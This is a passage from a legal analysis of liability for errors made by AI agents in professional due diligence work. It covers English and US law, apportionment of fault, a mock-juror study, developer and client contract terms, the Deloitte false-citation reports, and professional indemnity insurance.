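English law is narrower still, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers software only when it is part of a physical object. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts a smart fridge, which may fall within the Act, with standalone AI software, which probably does not. The Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out proposals, published on 8 October 2026, to extend the Act to software and AI systems, however they are supplied. The proposals would also allow compensation for destroyed data and for property used both privately and professionally. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to make final recommendations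 late that year. None of the main proposals would extend strict liability to a loss like the client's.

### When a developer has been careless

That leaves negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating that way. Unlike a spreadsheet, which adds up the column its user selected even if it is the wrong one, an AI agent may decide for itself which contracts to open, and its developer shaped how it makes such choices.

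The taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models are less exposed than developers of single-purpose tools, because a general model has so many uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee. The developer of an AI agent sold specifically for due diligence is therefore the most exposed, since the agent is both highly autonomous and narrow. If the consultancy instead used a general assistant that is also marketed for planning holidays, the assistant's developer could more easily say that it had not foreseen this use.

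Linking liability to autonomy creates a tension, because the taskforce makes an exception for acts of a kind that nobody could foresee, and greater autonomy makes a system's acts harder to foresee. A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce acknowledges courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the existing law. This is probably less of a problem for due diligence. Research has repeatedly found that AI agents leave things out and rely on misleading documents, so a developer could hardly call such errors unforeseeable.

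The taskforce's example of a duty further up the supply chain is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman, the tool's developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. An omission from a due diligence report fits most of that description. But the client's loss is financial, while the radiologist's patient suffers a physical injury, so the client would have to show that the developer took on responsibility towards it. A developer that has never heard of the client, and whose terms tell users to check everything, has probably not done so. The client would have a stronger case if the developer had joined a sales meeting and vouched for the AI agent's accuracy.

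Issuing software updates to deal with risks could also strengthen a claim against a developer, because it may make the developer more likely to have assumed a duty. A&O Shearman notes that this might discourage developers from fixing faults, but thinks other pressures more than offset this risk. A developer that leaves a known fault unfixed may breach whatever duty it does owe, and more people will suffer losses.

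In an example from Clyde & Co, a retailer's AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a popular product, and the retailer loses millions in sales. Because the loss is only financial, the retailer's chances of recovering the money depend mainly on its contract with the system's supplier. The consultancy is in a similar position with its developer. The client is worse off than both because it has no contract with the developer.

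### Two bills in Congress, and a project that avoids the question

American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A claimant could rely on careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. For a design claim, the claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available.

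The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which would remove the barrier that blocks the client's claim under ordinary product liability. But a company may not be able to sue under the bill. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and its headings refer to harm to businesses, yet the section that creates the right to sue lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. The client's lawyers would have to argue that Congress meant the wider definition to apply.

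A deployer would normally be liable under the bill only if it had substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The manager's ten-minute skim doesn't count as either. But the consultancy would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so the client could presumably still sue the consultancy for breach of contract.

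The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers of AI tools that professionals use to serve clients. If a doctor or lawyer relied on an AI system that made an error, the client could not sue the developer over it, provided the developer had published technical documentation about the model and clearly told professionals its limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The Act is built around professions with recognised standards and duties, so it suits law firms better than management consultancies, which might fall outside it.

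The case for each bill depends on who can best prevent the harm. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act think the developer can. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that AI companies often prefer a quick release to a safe design, and cites chatbots that contributed to teenagers' deaths. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) endorsed the bill because product liability gives companies a reason to consider safety throughout development, and the Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports it for similar reasons. In support of the RISE Act, Lummis argues that a professional who knows a tool's limits is best placed to check its output. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, gave that bill qualified support because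 it would require disclosure, but worried that a developer could keep its documents secret by giving up the liability shield.

Lummis's argument is weaker for omissions than for errors in the text. Documentation might usefully tell the manager that the AI agent sometimes relies on summaries, but the manager would still have to search the data room to find out whether it had done so this time. The AI LEAD Act has the opposite weakness, because a court would dismiss the claim under the Act against a deployer that had hardly looked at the output, as long as the deployer had neither modified nor misused the system and a solvent developer could be sued.

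Neither bill has made much progress. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists two more sponsors, who joined in March 2026, but no votes by the end of August. The RISE Act went to a Senate committee. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The American Law Institute is working on the same questions for judges, in a project it approved in October 2024 and describes in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project will produce a set of principles rather than a Restatement, because there are not yet enough cases to restate. The institute lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the participants, alongside judges, professors and practising lawyers. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, to keep its scope clear and to avoid overlap with separate work on copyright, defamation and privacy. It therefore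 excludes a client's financial losses from a wrong report, although the institute says it may consider a wider approach later.

Articles on the institute's website show that the basic question is unsettled even for physical harm. One defends negligence as the main rule for developers of large models. Another argues that American law was wrong to define a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's design, abandoning an older test based on what consumers expect. Under the older test, a buyer could argue that a due diligence tool should read the contracts, whatever its designers intended.

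### Dividing a £100,000 loss

Suppose the consultancy and the developer are both liable for a loss on a smaller job. The developer assured the client directly that its AI agent read every contract. The agent did not read them all, the consultancy failed to check, and the client lost £100,000. The judge finds the developer 60% to blame, the consultancy 30%, and the client 10% for ignoring a warning from its own lawyers.

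The court first deducts the client's own share of the loss, which leaves £90,000. Americans call this rule comparative fault. A few American states keep an older and harsher rule, contributory negligence, under which a client who is even 1% to blame recovers nothing. Many others reduce the damages in proportion to the client's share of the blame, but award nothing if that share reaches 50% or 51%.

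Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes £60,000 and the consultancy £30,000. Under joint and several liability, which is the English rule for defendants liable for the same damage, the client can collect the whole £90,000 from either. The client receives £90,000 under either rule if both can pay, but the results differ if one is insolvent. The table shows these results, along with those under two American compromises between the rules.

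| Rule | Client receives if the developer is insolvent | Client receives if the consultancy is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | £30,000 | £60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% to blame | £30,000 | £90,000 |
| Insolvent party's share divided among the others in proportion to fault | £75,000 | £85,714 |

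In the last row, the client shares the cost of the developer's insolvency. The consultancy's 30% fault and the client's 10% are in a ratio of three to one, so the consultancy pays £75,000 and the client bears £25,000. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a 1983 California case in which a court did this for two defendants who were 10% and 40% at fault, raising their shares to 20% and 80%.

Joint and several liability can be hard on a defendant who did little wrong, since someone 1% to blame may have to pay almost all of the damages. The case for it is stronger when that defendant chose the insolvent co-defendant. The consultancy selected the developer and could have looked at its accounts or asked about its insurance. The client probably did not know the consultancy was using this developer until something went wrong.

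A defendant that pays more than its share can seek a contribution from the others. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 gives this right, and the court decides what amount is just and equitable. If the consultancy paid the client £90,000 and the developer was solvent, the consultancy could expect to recover about £60,000 from the developer. A&O Shearman notes that the NHS trust with the faulty diagnostic tool could claim from the tool's developer in the same way.

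Under the Act, the consultancy can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the client for the same damage. In version B, the developer probably owed the client no duty to protect it from financial loss. If so, the consultancy cannot claim a contribution from the developer, however bad the software was, and can recover part of the £2 million only by suing under its own contract with the developer.

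According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado passed a law in May 2026 to replace its earlier AI Act. The new law divides fault between developers and deployers by how much each was to blame, but only for claims under state anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a lender's scoring tool unlawfully turned down an applicant because of race, a court might assign 70% of the fault to the developer that trained the tool and 30% to the lender that ignored the warning signs. The law would not apply to the client's claim over a missing contract, because that claim doesn't involve discrimination.

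### What mock jurors do with the AI system's share

Apportionment is simpler when a person made the mistake. Under the American rules, an employer that is vicariously liable takes on the employee's whole share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares to make 64%, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. An AI agent has no share of its own for a court to add to another party's. If jurors think the software was partly to blame, they have to assign that blame to someone else.

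Nguyen and colleagues tested where it goes, with 199 American adults whom they recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all with a $100,000 loss:

- A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to fake her kidnapping.
- A man passed on an AI-written diet to a friend and suggested fasting as well, which damaged the friend's kidneys.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
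- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from a shared server.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the developer and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the third, participants learned one of several sets of apportionment rules and repeated the task with a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars.

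Of the 190 participants who passed the researchers' checks on both cases, 36% blamed the AI system itself in at least one. Participants blamed it much more often in the cases about the novel and the deleted records, where the system had helped cause the harm, than in those about the kidnapping and the diet. Three people gave identical first answers about the novel, but their later answers differed.

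| | Victim | Developer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the developer the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| One raised everybody's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| One moved blame away from the developer | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

The third person's change would cost the victim $15,000. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%), some of the system's share moved to the victim, the user or both. Treating all 71 as a problem assumes that the developer should absorb the system's whole share, as an employer would. Many of those participants had only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, as courts often do when a defendant is insolvent. The victim or user received more blame than scaling up would have given them in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better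 evidence that something is going wrong, because scaling up does not favour the developer over anyone else.

Learning the apportionment rules made little difference. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the developer's share from 10% to 51%, the point at which the developer would become liable for everything, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless developers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. They acknowledge the cost to smaller companies. The change would not help a victim who had been assigned the AI system's blame, since a victim's share reduces the damages under either rule.

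The experiment is less informative about professional work. The editor who uploaded a novel instead of reading it resembles the consultancy's manager, but he was doing a friend a favour, and the harm was a leak rather than bad advice. None of the users had charged the victim £40,000 for careful work. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, so a consultancy might attract more of the AI system's blame than these users did, and a paying client might attract less. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors argue with one another, and in England a judge without a jury would almost certainly hear the client's claim. The study does show that removing an AI system from the list of possible wrongdoers doesn't automatically move its share of the blame to the company that built it.

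### Chains of AI agents from different companies

So far we have considered one AI agent and one developer. In many newer systems, a lead AI agent splits the job into parts and passes them to specialised AI agents, which other companies may have built. The lead agent can choose them while it works, so the consultancy may never learn which ones took part.

Suppose company X's lead AI agent sends the scanned supply contract to company Y's document reader, which uses company Z's text-recognition service. Z's service fails on this one poor scan and returns a blank page. Y's reader does not distinguish an unreadable file from an irrelevant one, so it reports that it found no relevant terms. X's agent then treats the file as unimportant without checking whether it was readable. Each developer can plausibly blame the other two.

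Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that existing doctrines fit such chains badly. Product liability's rules for components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, as a carmaker chooses its brakes, but here X's software chose Y's reader during the job. Vicarious liability requires someone to have authorised the work, and nobody at the consultancy authorised the use of Y or Z. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy does not settle which of the three companies should be liable instead. Joint and several liability could in principle cover such cases, but the claimant must still show that each defendant contributed to the loss, and the exchanges between AI agents often leave no usable record.

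The client can avoid most of this by suing the consultancy, which sold the report and is liable for its own failures regardless of which AI agent lost the contract. The consultancy has a harder task, because it must work out which supplier failed before it can recover anything. If its log contains only the lead AI agent's final answer, it may not discover that Z exists.

Srinivasan would require a record at every handoff of which AI agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it, and a standard way of identifying each AI agent. The record would solve most of the puzzle in the example by showing that the blank page came from Z and the misleading report came from Y. Legislators would still have to decide how to divide the loss. One option Srinivasan suggests is to presume that the lead AI agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That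 would give the consultancy one company to pursue, and X is better able than the consultancy to find out what its own software asked the others to do. But the presumption would help only if X owed the consultancy or the client a legal duty, and for a purely financial loss that will usually depend on a contract.

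## How contracts and insurance move the loss

If the client in version B wins its case, the court will order the consultancy to pay, but much of the money may come from somebody else. The consultancy's contract with the client may limit what it owes, and its contract with the developer determines how much it can recover for bad software. Its insurer may pay most of the rest.

### What developers promise their business customers

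Developers' standard terms leave nearly all the risk of a wrong answer with the deployer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers accept the output "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or complete. They must decide whether a person should review it, and must tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently.

Anthropic also excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to claims in negligence and strict product liability as well as contract. At the highest price in the *DeepFinance* tests, 1,000 reports cost about $12,000, so the consultancy could recover no more than that, which is less than 1% of the client's loss.

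OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement has a similar disclaimer and cap, but the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI also promises that its services will work broadly as their documentation describes. If the documentation described an AI agent as able to read scanned files and the agent could not, the consultancy might have a claim, though normally only up to the cap.

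Under the agreement, OpenAI will notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that makes an AI agent open fewer files might not count as a material reduction. Even when the clause applies, it lets the customer leave but doesn't provide compensation.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what its personal AI agents, called dots, and related features do on their behalf. Customers must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI tells users of its financial tools to apply independent professional judgement before relying on the output. The client is not a party to any of these terms, but its lawyers could use them as evidence that the consultancy knew it had to check the output.

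Developers accept some liability through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability. If a novelist sued the consultancy because an AI-written report reproduced passages from a novel, Anthropic or OpenAI would generally defend the claim and pay any damages, subject to exceptions. Google Cloud also gives copyright infringement as its example of a claim it would cover. Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities are limited to intellectual property, so they would not help with the missing supply contract.

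OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires the customer, here the consultancy, to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's own applications or content, and the liability cap does not apply to that indemnity. If the client sued OpenAI over the report, OpenAI could try to make the consultancy cover the claim.

Customers have even less protection when a product is in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for a beta service to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and provide no indemnity. A consultancy should check whether any research tool it uses is still in testing. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, for example, cover Co-Scientist, a system of several AI agents that helps researchers develop proposals.

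Many deployers buy from a supplier that builds on another company's model, and the supplier may promise less than the model's developer. IPsoft, a software company, states that it does not test or verify its AI features' output, and it will not cover claims that the output infringes others' rights. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that binds the customer to Anthropic's terms and repeats the warning about accuracy. Each supplier can pass the warning on to its customer, but the consultancy's client has paid £40,000 for careful work.

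These terms have a reasonable commercial explanation. If one report in 1,000 causes a £2 million loss, the average loss is £2,000 per report, roughly 200 times what the developer charges for the task. The developer of a general model doesn't know whether a customer is summarising an office lease or pricing a company, so it cannot easily charge for the risk. The consultancy knows what is at stake and sets its fee accordingly. This explanation is weaker for an AI agent sold specifically for due diligence, because its developer knows what customers will use it for.

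English law restricts some of these terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability for breach of contract only if the limit is reasonable. The same test applies to limits on liability for negligence that causes financial loss. But Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with British customers, and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin, so the Act would probably not help the consultancy. A large firm may be able to negotiate better terms, but a consultancy with ten staff will usually have to accept the standard ones.

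### What the consultancy agrees with its client

A consultancy normally sets out the work, the fee and the limits of its liability in an engagement letter. If the letter caps liability at £500,000, the client recovers that amount and bears the other £1.5 million. Another common term replaces joint and several liability with several liability, so the consultancy is liable only for its own share when other advisers are also at fault. Many letters also bar claims against individual employees, which would protect the junior and the manager.

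The 1977 Act is more useful to this client, since an English consultancy and an English client will normally choose English law. Judges consider the parties' bargaining strength and, for a cap, the firm's resources and whether it could have insured itself. In a 2012 case, the trustees of Ampleforth Abbey sued a firm that had managed building work at their school. The firm's terms capped its liability at its fees, about £111,000, although the contract required it to carry £10 million of insurance. The judge held the cap unreasonable. By the same reasoning, a consultancy that had promised to carry £5 million of cover would struggle to defend a cap equal to its £40,000 fee. A court would probably uphold a £1 million cap that the client's own lawyers had negotiated.

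The client can also use the letter to control how the consultancy uses AI. It could require the consultancy to get consent for each tool, keep the AI agent's logs, or have a named person look for a contract with each of the ten largest customers. A breach of the last requirement would be simple to prove, because the consultancy's records should show whether anybody looked.

A consent clause is less useful for recovering money, because the client would still have to prove that the unapproved AI agent caused its loss. A clause entitling the client to a partial refund if any cited source does not exist would not require that proof.

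### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automatically penalises welfare recipients. The fee was A$440,000, or about US$290,000, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy and give the department a formal statement of assurance about how the framework operated.

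Deloitte explained what went wrong in a letter of 2 September 2025, which Australia's Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. The firm had sent the employment department a proposal describing possible AI tools, their risks and how to reduce them. After an internal assessment, the department consented to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the code. The tool ran on the department's cloud account.

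At the end of the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to complete and format the citations. The letter mentions the department's consent only in connection with the code analysis. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to use generative AI responsibly, including by checking outputs against source materials. The team's review corrected some errors but missed others.

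The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by a colleague that he had never heard of. The book did not exist. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. The Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four academic references on 22 August, and Deloitte then checked the report and found further errors. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judge. Rudge considered this more serious than the false references because the government was relying on the report to state the law accurately.

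Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. As Paoli reports in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025), the firm issued a revised report that removed the invented material and disclosed the use of AI. Deloitte and the department both maintained that the substance was unaffected. An Australian senator called for a full refund.

This was a failure of AI-assisted work, not of an autonomous AI agent. The team ran the review and used AI for particular tasks, and the errors Deloitte described came from summarising and formatting at the end. An agent that chose its own sources might have produced the same false references, but it could also have made mistakes earlier in the research that checking footnotes would not reveal.

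If the department had sued in a court that applied the English rules, Deloitte could have been vicariously liable for employees who carelessly accepted false references, provided those employees owed the department a duty of their own. It would not have been vicariously liable for ChatGPT. Under the duty to supervise, the training would have counted in the firm's favour, but anyone could have looked up the references in minutes, and language models were already well known for inventing sources. The simplest claim would have been that Deloitte failed to do the work with reasonable care and skill, since a competent adviser does not attribute invented words to a judge.

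The department could therefore probably have proved a breach, but it would have struggled to prove a large loss. The report's recommendations had not changed, Deloitte was correcting the report, and nobody had identified any money the department lost because of a false footnote. A court might have awarded the difference in value between a properly checked report and the one the department received. If using the extra AI tools without consent was also a breach, the department would have had the same difficulty proving a large loss from it. The damages could have been much larger if the department had relied on the invented quotation to keep collecting penalties and later had to repay them.

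Neither side had much reason to go to trial. Deloitte had admitted the errors, and legal costs could easily have exceeded the amount in dispute. Deloitte also had future contracts to protect, because it had won the work through a government panel of management advisers. The finance department was considering whether the affair was a "Significant Event" under the panel's terms. Deloitte argued in its letter that neither the report nor the errors had a material adverse impact on the matters listed in that clause. The government could put pressure on Deloitte through these terms, and through its choice of future advisers, without proving a loss in court.

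If there had been a large loss, a statutory cap on damages might have applied. Deloitte's letter includes a notice that its liability is limited by a scheme under Australia's professional standards legislation. Under such schemes, members of a professional body get this cap in return for holding insurance or assets up to the capped amount.

### False references in other firms' reports

Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a 526-page health care report that Newfoundland and Labrador bought from Deloitte Canada for just under $1.6 million. The report cited invented papers and named real researchers as authors of work they had not done. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that it stood by its recommendations. By late November 2025, neither side had announced a refund.

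The province might have a better claim than the Australian department, because the report used invented papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If the province had spent money on a programme because of one of those conclusions, it could try to show that accurate research would have led it to choose differently. It would also have to prove that the programme was a worse choice, since a recommendation can be sound even if the papers cited for it don't exist.

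In 2026, several consultancies faced similar accusations about papers that no client had commissioned. KPMG withdrew a paper on AI agents that it had published in October 2025 (Sherman, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, 2026). GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the paper's 45 citations and found that only five led to real and correctly described sources (InternetUA, *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження*, 2026). GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but some organisations named in the paper, including UBS and the NHS, also said KPMG's claims about them were untrue (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026).

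PwC meant its "thought leadership" papers to win consulting work in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times (*PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations*, 2026). In November, Cawley reported as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies in an Accenture paper (*Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, 2026).

A reader who relied on one of these papers would have no contract with the firm, and a negligence claim over marketing material would probably fail under *Caparo*. UBS could object to false statements about its business, but being wrongly credited with using AI agents may not have caused it any loss. The firms' reputations suffered, but no client had a claim for bad advice. A client would have one if a consultant copied one of the false case studies into a report for that client.

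### When professional indemnity insurance covers an AI error

Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans usually call errors and omissions insurance, covers a firm's liability to clients and others for faulty professional work. The firm pays the first part of a claim, called the excess, and a typical policy then pays damages and legal costs up to a limit. Policies often exclude liability for promises that go beyond reasonable care. If the consultancy had guaranteed a complete list of contracts, it might itself have to pay for breaching that guarantee, whether a junior or an AI agent read the files.

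Many policies do not mention AI. A policy that covers any civil liability arising from the firm's professional work should still cover the client's claim in version B. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that silent wording could lead to disputed claims, including under errors and omissions policies. For instance, if a policy covers only mistakes by the firm's "partners and employees", an insurer might argue that an AI agent is neither. The consultancy could answer that the manager who approved the draft is an employee.

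Insurers have started to explicitly exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses mainly for injury and property damage. Lyons describes one that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion defines generative AI broadly, as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses.

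These exclusions matter little to the consultancy, because general liability insurance would not normally cover a client's overpayment anyway. An exclusion in its professional policy would matter much more. Verisk lists AI-assisted legal and financial services among the possible sources of professional liability, and Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading to errors and omissions policies too. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a particularly broad one that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

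A broadly worded AI exclusion in an insurance policy could exclude errors that have little to do with AI. Suppose a junior read every contract but missed the important one, and an AI tool only tidied the footnotes. The tool did not cause the loss, so an exclusion for claims arising out of AI should not apply. But if an AI agent summarised half the files and the junior used those summaries to decide which contracts to read, the insurer would have a much better argument for applying the exclusion. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

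It is not yet clear how many firms have lost cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers are filing more AI exclusions, but a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. Darryl Smith, a partner at Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real sign of how widely insurers intend to use them.

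The date of renewal can also determine whether an error is covered. Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work. Suppose the manager approves the report in 2026, the insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2027, and the client claims in 2028. The 2028 policy applies, so the consultancy has no cover for a report it wrote while it was insured. It can usually avoid this by finding the error and notifying its insurer before the old policy ends.

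Repeated errors can exceed a firm's cover because policies often treat connected claims as one. Suppose the consultancy's AI agent copied misleading summaries into ten reports, each client lost £2 million, and the policy pays up to £5 million per claim. If the claims count separately, each is within the limit. If the policy combines all claims with the same underlying cause, the insurer pays £5 million in total and the consultancy owes the other £15 million. Solicitors' standard policy wording combines fewer claims. In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that this wording combines similar errors only if the transactions are connected, so errors in ten unrelated purchases would probably count as separate claims.

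The table shows who would bear the client's £2 million loss if the policy had a £50,000 excess and a sufficient limit. It leaves out legal costs and the small sum the developer might owe.

| Situation | Client bears | Consultancy pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap in the engagement letter, and the policy covers AI errors | £0 | £50,000 | £1,950,000 |
| Liability capped at £500,000, and the policy covers AI errors | £1,500,000 | £50,000 | £450,000 |
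| No cap, but the policy excludes AI errors | £0 | £2,000,000 | £0 |
| No cap, the policy excludes AI errors, and the consultancy has only £300,000 | £1,700,000 | £300,000 | £0 |

If the consultancy becomes insolvent, an English client can claim directly from the consultancy's insurer. But the client gets only the rights the consultancy had under the policy, so a valid AI exclusion would defeat the client's claim as well.

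### Policies written for AI, and what insurers ask about review

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, reports that these are becoming more common, although much of the risk still falls under cyber, professional and other existing policies. Fenwick, a law firm, compares the change to cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. It finds that AI exclusions are so far more common than express cover.

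An insurance policy written for AI may not cover the error a firm is worried about. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched an AI policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses an AI system at the start, and the policy can pay for legal claims if the system later performs worse than expected. An AI agent that had always copied sellers' summaries would not have got worse, so the consultancy might have no cover for the missing contract. It would need a policy that covers wrong advice, whether or not the agent's performance has changed.

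Insurers that agree to cover AI work have good reason to ask how a firm reviews it. In England, a business buying insurance must disclose what it knows, or ought to know, that would influence a prudent insurer. Suppose the consultancy carelessly told its insurer that managers compare every report with the data room, when they skim each one for ten minutes. If the insurer charged a premium of £20,000 but would have charged £40,000 had it known, it can halve its payment, and the consultancy must pay about £1 million itself. The insurer can refuse the whole claim if the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, or if the insurer would not have offered cover had it known the truth.

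An insurer could also make human review a condition of the policy, but the required review would have to be of a kind that could catch the error. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer normally cannot rely on the breach of such a condition if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. If the policy required a person to verify every citation and nobody did, the consultancy could reply that verifying citations would not have revealed a missing contract. It could not make that argument if the policy had required someone to look for the ten largest customers' contracts.

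Questions taken from cyber insurance are unlikely to be enough. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it would benefit from demand for new evidence. But the point is easy to accept for due diligence, since strong passwords would not have helped the manager find the supply contract.

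### Whether insurance should be compulsory

The case for compulsory insurance is strongest when a deployer cannot pay. In the table, the consultancy with £300,000 earned fees from risky work but leaves its client with most of the loss. Lior's strict liability would not solve this, because a judgment against an insolvent firm is worth little under any standard of liability. Britain requires drivers to have insurance because they too may be unable to pay for the harm they cause.

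Some professions already require insurance. English law firms must carry at least £2 million or £3 million of cover per claim, depending on how they are organised, and their regulator sets the minimum terms. Those terms limit what an insurer can exclude, and the insurer must pay the client even if the firm gave false information when it bought the policy. Management consultancies have no general duty to insure, so a client could get very different protection from a law firm and a consultancy that used the same AI agent on the same files.

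The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems in 2020. The Commission left this requirement out of its AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn, but planned to review the question later.

The main objection is that insurers have too little loss data. If one AI-written report in 5,000 leads to a £2 million claim, the expected cost is £400 per report. If the true rate is one in 200, it is £10,000. An insurer that does not know which rate is right will either charge too much or risk large losses. If the law required cover, insurers would in effect decide which firms could use AI agents, and a careful small consultancy might be unable to afford a policy.

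Another difficulty, Lyons points out, is that AI can turn an isolated mistake into many identical ones. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 consultancies, each with a 1% chance of a £2 million claim in a year. It expects ten claims, costing £20 million in total. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500. But if 300 of the firms use the same AI agent and a bad update makes it skip scanned contracts, the insurer could face hundreds of claims at once. It would have had little warning of this from past claims against human analysts.

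These objections bear more on how to design a scheme than on whether to have one. Insurers will not gather much data about losses they exclude, and a compulsory scheme could require them to share anonymised claims records. The scheme could start with a low minimum, such as £250,000 per claim, and add government support for very large losses that affect many firms at once. Britain has done something similar for terrorism since 1993, after insurers withdrew cover for commercial property. But taxpayers would then bear part of the risk, which is hard to justify when the aim is to protect companies that buy other companies.

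Commercial clients, unlike pedestrians, can also protect themselves by contract. Before signing the engagement letter, a client could ask to see the consultancy's policy and require £5 million of cover with no AI exclusion, renewed for six years. Small businesses and individuals are less likely to know to ask. For them, a better first step than a general insurance duty would be for regulators to require cover for AI errors in professions where insurance is already compulsory. This would not protect clients of an unregulated consultancy, who would still have to read the policy.

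## What each rule gives firms reason to do about checking

A rule that makes a firm pay for its errors gives the firm a reason to look for them. Economists usually start with Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which compares the two rules by the benefits people get from an activity, minus the cost of taking care and the losses from accidents. For simplicity, it assumes that nobody minds risk for its own sake and that the legal system costs nothing to run.

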